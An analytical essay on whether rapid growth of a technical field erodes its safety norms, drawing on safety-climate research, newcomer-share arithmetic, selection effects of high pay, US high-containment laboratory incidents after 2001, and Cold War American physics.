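# Does rapid growth of a technical field erode its safety norms?

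## What safety norms are and how fast growth changes a workforce

A safety norm is a shared expectation, often unwritten, about how much care a piece of work requires. Colleagues enforce it through approval and disapproval. For example, they will criticize a chemist who leaves a reaction running unattended overnight, whether or not the laboratory has a rule against it. Pilots, reactor operators and software engineers also rely on such norms, because no rulebook covers every situation, and newcomers learn many of them from the people already there. If a technical field starts with a hundred careful people and doubles every year, it has 3,200 members after five years. Even if none of the original hundred has left, they make up only about 3% of the total, and their habits of care may or may not have survived the growth.

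The question has four competing answers. Newcomers may arrive faster than anyone can teach them, which weakens the norm by dilution. High pay may change who joins, which shifts the group's average attitude by selection even where the teaching works well. Production pressure (the demand from managers, customers, investors or rivals to deliver sooner or more cheaply) may cause the damage, with newcomers contributing little to it. Or growth may strengthen safety, since a larger field can pay for specialists, training and inspection and can write down its unwritten expectations.

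### Norm, culture and climate

A norm differs from a rule, and workers respond to both. Payne (2010) points out in *Leading and lagging* that employees infer what their workplace expects partly from its official safety goals and partly from what supervisors and co-workers do, and that the two may only partly match. To measure a norm, a researcher has to ask people what their colleagues would disapprove of, or watch what happens when somebody breaks it. The written policy is easier to obtain but may be a poor guide to the norm.

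Safety culture, the wider term, covers the beliefs and habits in an organisation or field that determine how much weight safety gets against other aims. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the phrase in its 1986 review of the Chernobyl accident. In *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes which ensure that nuclear safety issues, as an overriding priority, "receive the attention warranted by their significance". The group divided safety culture into the framework that managers provide and the response of individuals working within it. It expected managers, among other things, to have a policy that puts safety above production schedules when the two conflict, and enough experienced staff to do the work without undue haste.

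The idea of safety culture changed as more became known about Chernobyl. In the handbook chapter *Safety Culture*, Reiman and Rollenhagen (2017) recount that the 1986 review emphasized the operators' breaches of procedure, which made a good safety culture look much like obedience. By 1992 the advisory group had learned that the plant's chief engineer had approved some of the supposed violations, and that no procedure had covered some of the other hazardous actions. The operators probably did not know they were violating anything. People in a workplace can therefore regard dangerous practices as normal without thinking they are breaking rules.

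This makes culture hard to measure. The IAEA group called attitudes intangible and proposed judging them by tangible signs, using a long list of questions for organisations to ask themselves. It also foresaw that everyone would answer, "But this is what we do already". In the model of organisational culture that Reiman and Rollenhagen describe as the usual starting point, a layer of assumptions lies below the visible practices and stated values. Members teach these assumptions to new arrivals as the correct way to see things, but take them for granted and so cannot easily report them in a questionnaire.

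Most researchers settle for measuring safety climate, which is what workers say in surveys about how much priority their workplace gives safety. The psychologist Dov Zohar began this line of work in 1980, when he gave a 40-item questionnaire to workers in 20 industrial organisations in Israel. The scores correlated with safety inspectors' judgements of how effective each firm's safety programme was. According to Griffin and Curcuruto's review of the field, Zohar defined climate as a unified set of perceptions that workers hold about safety. Growth is relevant because it can affect the stability of the workforce, which Lyneis and Madnick (2009), in *Preventing Accidents and Building a Culture of Safety*, list with management commitment and open communication among the conditions that researchers expect to shape climate.

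How much a climate score is worth is in dispute. The Australian offshore energy regulator, in NOPSEMA's *Human Factors* (2020), denies that perception surveys measure safety culture at all, and warns that the scores do not reliably predict major accidents. The US National Academies, writing on offshore safety, recommend regular assessments of culture and think the results hold promise as early warnings. The studies that Reiman and Rollenhagen collect give each side something:

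- Morrow and colleagues had 2,876 responses from 63 US nuclear plant sites. Sites with lower scores tended to have more unplanned reactor shutdowns, but the links between culture and performance were more consistent within the same year than a year later.
- Bergman and colleagues matched 7,467 responses from 42 chemical worksites in 12 countries to more than 14,000 incident records. Climate did predict incidents, though it predicted the most severe ones over the shortest period.

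In one case, however, a 2003 survey on the Norwegian oil and gas installation Snorre Alpha gave no sign of the problems that two investigations found after a very serious incident there in 2004 (Antonsen, *Assessing safety culture*). So a climate score probably gives some information about the near future, but rather less about the rare disasters that people most want to foresee. Comparing scores between industries is riskier still, because very few of the many questionnaires in use have kept the same structure from one setting to another (Kines, 2011).

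### How newcomers learn a norm

Socialisation is the process by which a newcomer learns and accepts a group's norms. Edgar Schein followed several classes of MIT management graduates into their early careers. In *Organizational Socialization and the Profession of Management*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, he reported that newcomers learn from official literature, the example of senior people, a boss's instructions, colleagues who joined a little earlier, and the rewards and punishments for their own attempts. Often something has to unsettle them before they are ready to learn. One engineering manager gave each recruit a circuit that violated textbook principles and asked for a diagnosis. The recruit would say it could not work. The manager then switched it on, said the firm had been selling it for years, and asked why it worked. None could explain it, and all were readier to be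 taught afterwards. The method is crude and takes an experienced person's time for every recruit.

Schein also noticed that newcomers learn the values of their immediate group much faster than those of the organisation. One graduate joined a cost-cutting team, and his new colleagues showed him how to pad his expense account. If the same holds for safety, the norms newcomers learn depend heavily on their closest colleagues, who in a fast-growing group may be new themselves.

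Van Maanen and Schein (1977), in *Toward a theory of organizational socialization*, a working paper that became a much-cited chapter in 1979, sorted the ways of bringing people in into pairs of opposite tactics. Later researchers usually count six. An organisation can

- train newcomers as a group or one at a time;
- take them away from the work to train them, or let them learn on the job;
- lead them through a known sequence of steps, or leave the order open;
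- tell them how long each stage will last, or not;
- give them an experienced role model, or none;
- affirm the identity they arrive with, or try to strip it away.

The theory links each tactic to whether the newcomer will carry on the role as it stands or remake it. Safety norms are usually best carried on unchanged. *Socialization practices and their consequences* (Epstein, 1983) argues that formal training apart from the job tends to reproduce the existing way of working, because it teaches attitudes and leaves little room for doubt. A role model the newcomer can follow tends to have the same effect. Learning on the job is "sink or swim", and its result depends on who does the teaching. Training people in groups carries another risk, because recruits who spend their time together may unite against the organisation.

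Some evidence supports the broad pattern. Ashforth and Saks, in *Socialization tactics*, surveyed business graduates four and ten months into new jobs. Those with a more structured induction reported changing their roles less and feeling more committed to the organisation. These are self-reports from business graduates, and the survey did not cover safety.

Epstein interviewed 13 supervisors in the main engineering group of a fast-growing computer firm and found that the firm picked recruits whose personalities already fitted, which produced a rather uniform staff. This suggests that a firm has less to teach if it can hire people who already hold its norms, but it may not be able to keep finding them while it doubles in size.

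### A field is not an organisation

Most of this research is about organisations, but the question here is about fields. Managers in an organisation can write a policy, set up an induction course and dismiss people. A field such as civil engineering or machine learning has no managers to do this, and its norms spread through university training, journals, conferences and people changing jobs.

Norms can still belong to a field. Reiman and Rollenhagen cite studies in which professional groups formed subcultures around the kind of work they did rather than the unit that employed them, and they give doctors and pilots as examples of professions whose culture crosses organisational boundaries. Schein writes in MIT Sloan Management Review that schools socialise students towards a profession, while organisations socialise them to be effective members. Managers who spent a year at MIT moved towards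 the faculty's views on business questions, but within a year of leaving they had largely moved back. If attitudes to risk behave like attitudes to business, a safety norm that people learn in training will fade wherever the employer does not share it, and a field can lose a norm while some of its organisations keep it.

### The newcomer share

How fast does growth change who is in the room? The newcomer share is the fraction of a workforce that joined within the last year. Call yearly growth g and the fraction of people who leave each year q, and start with N people. A year later there are N(1 + g). Of the original N, qN have left and N(1 − q) remain. Everyone else is new, which makes N(1 + g) − N(1 − q) = N(g + q) newcomers. Dividing by the new total gives

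newcomer share = (g + q) / (1 + g)

The formula leaves out recruits who join and leave within the same year. If a group of 100 loses 10% of its members each year and grows by 5%, 10 people leave and 15 join, so 15 of 105 are new, or about 14%. If the group doubles in a year instead, 10 leave and 110 join, so 110 of 200 are new, or 55%.

In the slow-growing group, 10 of the 15 recruits take over a job that somebody has just left, compared with only 10 of the 110 in the doubling group. The other 100 fill posts that did not exist a year earlier, so they have no predecessor to copy, although they may copy an older colleague instead.

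The exit rate, q, affects the newcomer share most when growth is slow. Raising q from 10% to 20% lifts the newcomer share from 14% to 24% at 5% growth, but only from 55% to 60% in a group that doubles. A workforce with no growth will still be 55% new if 55% of its people leave every year. A study that finds harm where there are many newcomers may therefore have found an effect of turnover rather than growth. Newcomer shares also differ between a field and its organisations, because an engineer who moves between rival firms is new to the second firm but not to the field. In a field where people change employers often, the typical company's newcomer share will be well above the field's own.

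One year is also an arbitrary cut-off. In *How long are newcomers new in different occupations?*, Capitano, Mishra and colleagues (2021) asked board members of professional associations in 35 occupations how long newcomers take to settle in. For computer and IT analysts, the average answers were about six months to know their responsibilities and be accepted by colleagues, but 30 months to master the work. Only four people answered for that occupation, and they disagreed widely, so the 30-month figure is uncertain. If it is even roughly right, a one-year newcomer share understates how many people are still learning.

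Extending the sum is easy if growth and exit stay constant and people leave at the same rate whatever their tenure, meaning the time they have been there. The share with less than k years' tenure is then 1 − ((1 − q)/(1 + g))^k. With 10% exit:

| Yearly growth | Under 1 year | Under 2 years | Under 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 27% | 37% |
| 50% | 40% | 64% | 78% |
| 100% | 55% | 80% | 91% |

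If the job takes 30 months to learn, about a third of the slow-growing workforce is still learning it, compared with 86% of the workforce that doubles every year. Survey results also go out of date quickly in the doubling workforce, because a year after a climate survey, only 45% of the workers were there to answer it.

### What would count as erosion

Erosion of a safety norm can mean that people care less about safety, that they follow safe practices less often, or that accidents become more common. One of these can change without the others.

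A workforce's average concern for safety can fall without anyone changing their mind. Suppose veterans score 80 on some scale of concern and newcomers score 60. The average is 77 when newcomers make up 14% of the workforce and 69 when they make up 55%. Researchers call a difference between people who joined at different times a cohort effect, and a change that affects everyone at once a period effect. A single average cannot distinguish the two, but they need different remedies. Better induction might close a gap between cohorts, but it would do little about a decline that also affects veterans.

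Accident figures can also be a poor measure of conduct for other reasons. Lyneis and Madnick's simulation model separates how faithfully people follow the rules, how good the rules are, and how often incidents happen. Incidents still happen when everyone follows a bad rule, and people can skip a check for years without harm if the equipment tolerates errors. Newcomers who care as much about safety as veterans may still have more accidents because they have not yet mastered the work, so accident figures can rise while the norm is intact. The number of accidents will also double when a workforce doubles, even if each person's risk stays the same, so only rates per worker or per hour worked are useful. Where serious accidents are very rare, even the rate may not reveal a change for a decade.

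A site with a poor safety record can even report better safety attitudes than safer sites do. James (2023), a master's thesis, compared worksites and found that the one with the worst safety performance, including a recent injury that led to lost working time, reported the best safety climate on all eight dimensions measured. The study is small and I would not rely on it alone, but Payne's point that climate can follow incidents as well as predict them gives a reason to expect such cases. An accident may prompt a safety campaign, which may then raise the climate scores.

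## The view that newcomers arrive faster than norms can be taught

The dilution view starts from the fact that much of what careful workers know is tacit. They have not written it down and often cannot explain it. An experienced microbiologist may sense that a colleague is working too fast, or remember why the laboratory once left a step out of a protocol. A recruit can read the protocol in an afternoon but has to learn the rest by working beside someone who knows it.

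Teaching of this kind takes time from experienced people, and growth makes them scarce. Some American laboratories that handle dangerous microbes pair each inexperienced worker with a mentor for up to a year, according to the Government Accountability Office's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009). The mentor keeps a checklist of operations that the worker must carry out responsibly before working alone. Suppose that only people with at least three years' tenure can be mentors, and that 10% of the workforce leaves each year. If the workforce grows by 5% a year, it has more than four possible mentors for every first-year recruit. If it doubles every year, it has six recruits for every possible mentor, which is too many for one-to-one teaching.

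Recruits without a mentor learn from one another, much as Schein's management graduates learned from their immediate colleagues. A team of recruits will probably settle on shared habits quickly, whether or not those habits are good.

Growth also weakens correction, because somebody who knows the norm has to see the breach. If a worker skips a check in front of three colleagues picked at random, the chance that none of them has at least three years' tenure is about 5% in the slow-growing workforce and 75% in the one that doubles. Managers can lower that chance by spreading veterans across teams, or raise it by putting all the recruits into new teams of their own.

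If nobody objects, the worker may reasonably conclude that the check is optional. The worker can't tell colleagues who have never heard of the rule from colleagues who approve of skipping it, because both stay silent. Next year's recruits then see people working without the check and have no reason to think anything is missing. This account is appealing partly because it doesn't assume that anyone cares less about safety than the founders did. Researchers have also used formal models and experiments to study how fast a group can take people in before this happens.

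The argument has some gaps, because newcomers to a firm may have learned the norm at their last one, and a firm can teach recruits in groups instead of relying on mentors. Stoa, in *Safety exists in the context*, surveyed 463 people in their first year at 30 sites of a manufacturing company. Those who had gone through a more structured induction reported settling in better and knowing more about safety. This is weak evidence because they rated their own knowledge, but it suggests that the number of veterans is not the only limit on teaching. Firms that meet a surge in demand with temporary staff may have a harder time. Clarke (2003), in *The contemporary workforce*, reviewed research on changing employment arrangements and argued that contingent and contract workers are harder to bring into a safety culture than permanent ones.

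### New organisations and new people

The best-known version of a related argument is in the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's 1965 essay *Social Structure and Organizations*, which proposed that new organisations fail more often than old ones. He called this the liability of newness. People in a new organisation have to learn roles that nobody there has held before, and they lose time and get angry working out who does what. They also have to rely on strangers and lack settled relationships with customers and suppliers.

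Stinchcombe was explaining why organisations die and did not study accidents, but his reasons apply fairly well to safety. They differ from dilution in one important respect. A new laboratory staffed entirely by veterans would have plenty of experience but no settled way of deciding who checks the air pressure. An old laboratory that hires too quickly has settled procedures but too few experienced staff. A field can grow by opening new organisations or by enlarging old ones.

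### Tenure and agreement about safety

If norms take time to pass on, people at sites with longer-serving staff should agree more about how their workplace treats safety. Beus, Bergman and Payne (2010), in *The influence of organizational tenure on safety climate strength*, tested this at a large international chemical company. In late 2007, 8,790 employees and contractors answered a safety survey, a response rate of 43%. They rated eight statements, such as that site management considers health and safety when it sets production schedules. The researchers measured disagreement at each of 80 worksites by the spread of the answers, and compared it with the site's average tenure. Across the sites, average tenure was 8.6 years.

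Sites with longer average tenure showed less disagreement (a correlation of −0.24). But the link was weaker and no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the workers' average age, the riskiness of the work and the site's average climate score.

An extra year of average tenure went with a bigger gain in agreement at sites where average tenure was already long. Beus and colleagues had argued for the opposite pattern, because earlier studies had found that newcomers do most of their adjusting early on. They called the result surprising and suggested that people who do not fit in may take years to leave, or that workers bring their views into line when they start to want promotion. If the first explanation is right, part of the effect is selection and has little to do with teaching.

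This is a problem for the dilution view, at least for the version in which newcomers learn most of the norms in a good first year. It could also mean that agreement takes far longer than a year to build, in which case a fast-growing workforce would go without it for a long time. The survey data can't show which reading is right, because the survey compared different sites at one time and did not follow any site through a hiring boom. Agreement also doesn't guarantee safety, since workers can agree that their managers ignore it. Average tenure had only a weak, non-significant correlation (0.15) with how good the climate was.

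### American biodefence laboratories after 2001

In September and October 2001, letters containing anthrax spores went through the US post to two senators and members of the media. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died, according to *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (Rhodes 2007), testimony to Congress by GAO's chief technologist. Federal health officials concluded that the country had too little laboratory space for developing vaccines and treatments against such weapons. Spending on new biodefence research soon reached about $1 billion a year, and federal agencies, states, universities and companies began building laboratories.

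The work requires high containment. Biosafety level 3 is for microbes such as anthrax that can cause lethal infections through the air, and calls for controlled access and an airflow that draws inward. Level 4, for agents such as Ebola, adds air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets and a shower on the way out. Institutions that hold any of the germs and toxins on a government list, known as select agents, must register with one of two federal regulators. The larger programme belongs to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. GAO compiled its figures:

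| CDC's select agent programme | 2004 | 2008 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions with level-3 laboratories | 150 | 242 | +61% |
| Level-3 laboratories | 415 | 1,362 | +228% |
| People cleared for access | 8,335 | 10,365 | +24% |
| Inspectors | 25 | 28 | +12% |
| Oversight budget | $14.2m | $12.1m | −15% |

Universities added the most laboratories, increasing their number from 120 to 474. These figures miss the first two years of the boom because full registration became compulsory only in November 2003, and an institution could count either a single room or a whole suite as one laboratory. The figures also leave out laboratories that hold no select agents. Nobody knew how many of those there were, and none of the 12 federal agencies GAO asked had the job of counting them. Level-4 laboratories are easier to track. The country had five before the attacks and seven in operation by mid-2009,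 with a total of 13 expected once those planned or under construction had opened.

The conditions for dilution seem to have been present. Many of the laboratories were new and were hiring new workers, and each inspector had about 49 level-3 laboratories to cover, up from 17. There were no national training standards and no standard test of competence. Institutions did not have to report their workers' qualifications, so regulators knew little about the new workers. Rhodes told Congress in 2007 that the risks would be greater for new laboratories with less experience. Two years later GAO was more cautious and wrote that the relative risk of new and established laboratories "is not known".

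### The infection at Texas A&M

The case that drew the most attention to the boom began on 9 February 2006 at Texas A&M University. Researchers there were turning *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes fever and sometimes attacks the nervous system, into an airborne mist for an experiment. They brought in a worker from another laboratory who could run the aerosol chamber. She cleaned the chamber afterwards and became infected, probably through her eyes, since her protective glasses did not fit tightly.

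Nobody noticed the exposure, and CDC inspectors found nothing wrong on a routine visit 13 days later. The worker fell ill more than six weeks after the exposure, and her doctor first took it for flu. She became seriously ill before she remembered the experiment, and a state laboratory confirmed the infection in mid-April. The university did not tell CDC, although the law required it to. Rhodes testified that when GAO's staff visited that November and asked about exposures, officials who knew of the case did not mention it. The case became public in 2007, after a watchdog group obtained documents under the state's freedom of information law. CDC then found unreported signs of exposure to a second microbe, the one that causes Q fever, and suspended all of the university's select agent work. In 2008 the university paid a $1 million fine, a record for the programme.

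The worker had a doctorate in microbiology, had directed a level-2 laboratory for five years and had long experience with tuberculosis bacteria, but she had no authorisation to work with *Brucella* and no training in it. GAO thought that her experience with tuberculosis might have given her a false sense of security. A count of newcomers by tenure would have missed her, because she was new to the task but not to the field. Officials were responsible for the concealment, and GAO's experts thought that only an organisation's top leaders, backed by the regulator, could overcome that kind of reticence.

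### The 2014 incidents at CDC

One of two serious lapses at CDC's laboratories in 2014 closely fits the dilution argument. A laboratory that supported the country's bioterrorism response wanted to try a faster way of identifying bacteria, and its supervisor told a scientist to get the method from colleagues who had used it on *Brucella*. Those colleagues killed their samples with chemicals and did not filter them. This was safe for *Brucella*, which forms no spores, but anthrax forms spores that can sometimes survive the chemicals. CDC's investigation (2014) reports that the scientist knew the laboratory always filtered anthrax DNA samples before they left containment, but assumed filtering was unnecessary because the borrowed protocol did not include it.

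The scientist also checked the samples for growth after 24 hours, although the colleagues had recommended 48, and then moved them to laboratories with less protection. A second scientist was there to learn the procedure from the first. Staff found the mistake a week later, only because a steriliser's door had been hard to open, so the test plates had gone back into the incubator. Nobody became ill, and CDC judged exposure extremely unlikely.

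Here the lack of an instruction was taken as permission, and people in another laboratory had the knowledge that would have prevented the error. CDC's findings included inadequate oversight of "a relatively new laboratory scientist". But the supervisor had asked for dangerous strains where harmless ones would have done, and had not required a written plan. Neither the supervisor nor the scientist knew of the published studies that recommended filtering. The same laboratory had sent out live anthrax by mistake in 2006 and had then adopted new rules, but it had written them for DNA samples and did not apply them to this work. *U.S. inspectors find further anthrax violations, mishandling* (Begley and Morgan, 2014), a Reuters report, says a second inspection found disinfectant past its use-by date and keys left in refrigerators that held anthrax, lapses that are difficult to blame on one recent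 arrival.

In the other lapse, in January 2014, a scientist contaminated a culture of a mild bird flu strain with the far more dangerous H5N1, and CDC unknowingly shipped it to a poultry laboratory, where chickens began to die. The procedure the scientist described needed at least 90 minutes, but door and freezer records show that the scientist had only 51, including time for a shower. According to CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014), the scientist admitted to hurrying for a noon meeting, at a time when the whole division was under pressure to produce data for the World Health Organization. The team leader learned of the contamination in May, and CDC's leadership in July. The report describes both the scientist and the team leader as experienced.

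At a press conference that July, a reporter asked CDC director Tom Frieden whether the common factor was inexperienced juniors or seniors who had grown lax. He replied that the problem was systems that failed to prevent mistakes reliably, not individuals, according to the transcript in ISHN's *CDC chief on recent lab incidents* (2014). An agency head has obvious reasons to prefer that answer, but it fits both investigations, since neither laboratory had an approved written procedure for its work.

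### Did the rate of incidents rise?

By October 2007 newspapers were running headlines such as Claims Journal's *Report Finds Accidents at Nation's High-Risk Biolabs Increasing* (2007). The increase was in the number of reports laboratories sent to regulators, and the number of registered level-3 laboratories had nearly tripled since 2004.

Henkel, Miller and Weyant (2012), in *Monitoring Select Agent Theft, Loss and Release Reports in the United States*, counted 727 reports to CDC between 2004 and 2010, or roughly one a year for every hundred people with clearance. Of these, 639 were releases and none was a theft, and few workers caught an infection, as Cossins noted in *Dude, Where's My SARS?*. A seven-year total cannot show whether the rate went up or down. Infections should be a more reliable measure than spills, but they are too rare to help much. Another count, reported in CIDRAP's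 *395 mishaps at US labs risked releasing select agents*, included only seven.

Yearly rates would also be hard to trust because reporting habits changed. Texas A&M, for example, did not report raised antibody levels in its Q fever workers until inspectors found them in 2007. It then reported every new case for a while, but later decided that a raised level without symptoms did not count as an exposure and stopped reporting such cases. Its figures would have risen and then fallen without any change in how safely people worked. Other institutions also had good reason to report more after the fine and the CDC's new guidance in January 2008 on what to report.

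Canada has better data because its surveillance system measures exposures against the number of laboratory licences. It recorded 67.5 confirmed exposures per 1,000 licences in 2024, against an average of 55.5 from 2016 to 2023, according to *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*. This rise of about a fifth was not statistically significant, so even with this denominator it may be noise.

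### Newcomers or veterans?

Of the people whose mistakes led to these incidents, only the anthrax scientist was new to the laboratory in any ordinary sense. The man accused of the crime that set off the boom was also experienced. In 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked at the Army's infectious disease institute for 28 years, as the sole sender of the anthrax letters. He died before any trial.

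A few famous cases are a poor sample, and the more systematic evidence is limited. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* describes nine infected workers. Experience is known for eight, with a median of six years, and four of the eight had fewer than five. The infection records do not show what share of all Canadian laboratory workers have fewer than five years' experience, so they cannot establish whether newcomers are overrepresented. Even a clear excess among newcomers might reflect a lack of practice rather than a safety norm they had not learned.

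Growth also did not cause all of the lax habits. The building boom had barely begun when the Army inspected Ivins's institute in the spring of 2002, seven months after the letters. The inspection found poorly documented safety procedures, unreported exposures, and junior staff with inadequate training who sometimes supervised safety. These are almost exactly the problems the dilution view predicts for an overstretched laboratory. The CDC anthrax laboratory also opened before the boom, in 1999.

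The boom was also a weaker test of dilution than the laboratory count suggests. The number of cleared people rose by 15% in 2005, 6% in 2006 and 3% in 2007, then fell by 1% in 2008. If a tenth of them left each year (an assumption, since GAO gives no exit rate), the newcomer share fell from about 22% in 2005 to 9% in 2008, well below the 55% of a workforce that doubles in a year. Laboratories multiplied much faster than people, so the case is closer to Stinchcombe's new organisations than to a rapid influx of recruits. Individual laboratories may have had far more newcomers than the average. Regulators would have needed incident rates by laboratory age and staff tenure to find out whether those laboratories were the dangerous ones.

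## The view that high pay changes who joins

A laboratory could give every recruit a mentor and still end up with a staff who care less about safety than its founders did. A mentor can show a recruit which samples to filter, but has much less influence over why the recruit wanted the job. The selection view is about such motives, and the argument for it has four steps:

1. People who join an obscure, poorly paid field mostly come for reasons other than money, often because they share its founders' concerns.
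2. When pay rises, people join who would otherwise have gone elsewhere.
3. These people care less, on average, about the founding concerns.
4. They still care less after hiring and training.

If all four hold, the average must fall, but each is an empirical claim that could be false. The second is the most likely to hold, because better pay usually draws more applicants. The third is the most open to dispute, and economists have tested it in field experiments that vary the pay in job adverts. The fourth fails if employers screen for attitudes, or if newcomers gradually take on their colleagues' values, as Schein's management graduates did. So when supporters of this view say that even perfect teaching would not help, they mean teaching that tells people what the norm requires without making them care about it.

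A simple model shows why the third step is plausible. Suppose 100 qualified people could each earn $150,000 a year elsewhere. Each also values working for the field's cause at some amount, and these amounts are spread evenly from nothing to $100,000 a year. A person joins if the field's pay plus that amount is at least $150,000.

| The field's pay | Number who join | Average value they put on the cause | Share who would have come for $70,000 |
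|---|---|---|---|
| $70,000 | 20 | $90,000 | 100% |
| $110,000 | 60 | $70,000 | 33% |
| $150,000 | 100 | $50,000 | 20% |

The 20 most committed people join at every level of pay. Above $150,000, average commitment stops falling because everyone already wants to join. Who joins then depends on whom employers choose. If there are only 20 posts and employers ignore commitment, about four of the 20 most committed people will get one.

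The model leaves out two factors that could reverse the result. Low pay also keeps out committed people who have debts or children to support, and higher pay lets them in. The field's founding cause may also have nothing to do with caution. People who build rockets because they love it may well take more risks than people who want a steady career, in which case higher pay could make the field safer.

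### What pay does to people already there

Pay may also change the behaviour of existing members. Economists call it crowding out when a payment weakens someone's moral or personal reasons for doing something. The economist Bruno Frey, who developed the idea, argued that this happens when people experience the payment as a form of control. In 1993 he and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss village whether they would accept a nuclear waste store there, and about half said yes. When the researchers also offered yearly compensation, only a quarter did.

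Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported a similar effect in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). Six of ten day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late. Late pick-ups roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently come to see late pick-up as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the staff.

It's hard to know how far such results apply to salaries. In another experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, students who earned a small commission for collecting charity donations brought in less than unpaid students, but a larger commission made up most of the difference. High pay may therefore do less damage than a token sum. A salary also rewards the job as a whole. A bonus for finishing on time seems closer to the day-care fine, because it puts a price on the delay that a careful worker might cause.

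The other mechanism is the cost of objecting. Many companies grant shares that employees receive in instalments over several years. Employees who leave early lose the shares they haven't yet received, which are called unvested. Suppose an engineer has $1 million in unvested shares and believes that objecting to a product launch carries a 10% chance of dismissal. Objecting then has an expected cost of $100,000, before counting lost salary. With $50,000 unvested, the expected cost would be $5,000. If the share price quadruples, so does the cost, even though the engineer's opinion of the launch hasn't changed.

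This cost is lower if a rival employer would replace the shares. Money that has already vested may even make people bolder, since it can support them through a year without work. The amount an employer can still withhold probably matters more than total pay.

Crowding out and unvested pay can affect veterans as much as newcomers, so they would appear as period effects, while selection produces a cohort effect, a difference between people who joined at different times. An anonymous survey might miss the effect of unvested pay entirely, because people can keep quiet at work and still be just as worried.

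### American physics after 1945

American physics grew rapidly during the Cold War. In *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, the historian David Kaiser (2012) calculates that the yearly number of new physics doctorates doubled every 1.7 years between 1945 and 1951, growing about 50% a year. At the pace of the 1930s, doubling would have taken 18 years. American universities awarded 24,000 physics doctorates between 1945 and 1975, and the number of institutions awarding them rose from 52 in 1950 to 148 in 1970.

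The workforce grew more slowly than the yearly intake. The number of Americans with doctorates in the sciences and engineering rose by 136% between 1950 and 1963, or about 7% a year. Physics grew faster than most other sciences, but its whole workforce was probably far from doubling every year.

Much of the new money came from the military, which supplied 98% of the funds for academic physics research in 1954. A good deal of it reached physicists as industrial salaries. *California dreamin'* (Leslie, 2021) describes how West Coast aerospace firms competed for them. Hughes Aircraft offered top salaries and promised "luxury living in California" on its recruiting posters. Autonetics, which made missile guidance systems, built its staff a 20-acre recreation centre with a pool and a small golf course. Kaiser called the change the "suburbanization" of American physics. In an MIT lecture, Kaiser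 (2020) said that job adverts in the magazine *Physics Today* mostly promoted a comfortable family life rather than interesting research.

Leslie's account is more mixed, since the employers it describes evidently believed that physicists still cared about physics. The same firms also advertised hard problems and brilliant colleagues, and Hughes hired the physicist Richard Feynman to give weekly lectures. The founding director of another company's research centre was convinced that an academic style would appeal most to the scientists he wanted.

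Pay was also only one of the attractions. In economists' standard model, high wages draw students into a field until there are too many of them and wages fall. Kaiser points out that no version of this model has ever accurately predicted the supply of scientists, and he prefers to compare the boom to a speculative bubble. Officials and journalists kept repeating the misleading claim that the Soviet Union was training two to three times as many scientists and engineers as the United States. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Congress funded 7,000 new graduate fellowships in four years. Until the late 1960s, science students could also defer military service. Someone who studied physics to stay out of Vietnam fits the general selection argument, but pay had little to do with that choice.

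The boom ended abruptly. The number of new doctorates peaked in 1971 and had fallen by 47% by 1980. At the 1971 peak, 1,053 physicists registered with the profession's job placement service, which had 53 jobs to offer.

### What older physicists complained about

Complaints began as early as 1950, when a physicist told the psychologist Ann Roe that married students' wives expected them home by half past five, and said, "Now the laboratories are dark at night." The remark appears in Kaiser's lecture slides, *Cold War Classroom* (2020).

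Near the end of the boom, John Slater, who had run MIT's physics department in the 1930s, made a fuller case in *The Graduate Student* (Slater, 1969). He wrote that students had become more conformist and looked for a safe place in a distinguished professor's group. He thought that money came more easily than in his day and that the demand for scientists was pushing people of limited ability into the field. Before the war, he wrote, "nobody without a real flair for physics" would have considered entering it.

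This is a selection argument, although it concerns talent at least as much as motive. But Slater suspected that the country had as many really good physicists as ever in proportion to its population, and that they were only a smaller share of a much larger profession. In the table, too, the number of committed people stays at 20 while their share of the field falls.

His complaint is also a reason not to assume that a field's early members were the careful ones. He thought the newcomers were too cautious, and he fondly remembered that his own students had once planned to turn MIT's buildings into a roller-skating rink. He meant caution about careers and research topics, and people who are careful about their careers may also be slow to object to a superior's decision.

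Women's share of physics bachelor's degrees fell from about 16% in the 1930s to 4% in the 1950s, and their share of doctorates fell from 4% to 2%. Pay does not obviously explain this decline. Some employers openly excluded people. The US Naval Academy, for example, told applicants for a physics post in 1953 that they had to be white, male and American.

### How larger classes changed what physicists taught

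The best evidence that the boom changed physicists' norms comes from how they taught quantum mechanics. The theory predicts the results of experiments extremely well, but physicists have argued since the 1920s about what it implies about the world. Before the war, American teachers treated that argument as part of the subject. J. Robert Oppenheimer gave it nearly a fifth of his lecture notes at Berkeley, and examiners at Caltech asked doctoral students about it. By the 1950s most courses had turned to calculation. One Caltech student complained in 1953 that his work on paradoxes "was of no use in the exam".

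To find out why, Kaiser's *Quantum Legacies* (2020) compared lecture notes from 1950s graduate courses. On average, according to his slides, courses that kept the older style had about 13 students and spent 12.8% of their material on interpretation. The more practical courses had about 39 students and spent 2.6%. Essays take longer to mark than calculations, and open-ended discussion is difficult in a full lecture hall.

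Kaiser also considered whether war work had made physicists more practical, but Lothar Nordheim, who had directed the physics division at the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory, went on to teach a philosophical course to a dozen students at Duke in 1950. Another possibility was that industrial employers wanted physicists who could calculate, but Kaiser found no correlation between a department's style of teaching and where its students found jobs. In western Europe, where there was little pressure from enrolment, textbooks kept their long philosophical sections. Departments were not randomly assigned large or small classes, so other differences between them may also have affected how they taught, but the comparison with Europe makes class size a fairly convincing cause.

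When enrolments collapsed, much of the old style returned. Stanford's intake of graduate students fell from 37 in 1969 to 16 in 1972, and that year 40% of its exam problems included essay or short-answer questions, nearly double the earlier proportion. A change in who joined could have contributed, since students who entered physics with such poor job prospects may have been unusually devoted to it, but the professors wrote the exams, and most of them had been there throughout.

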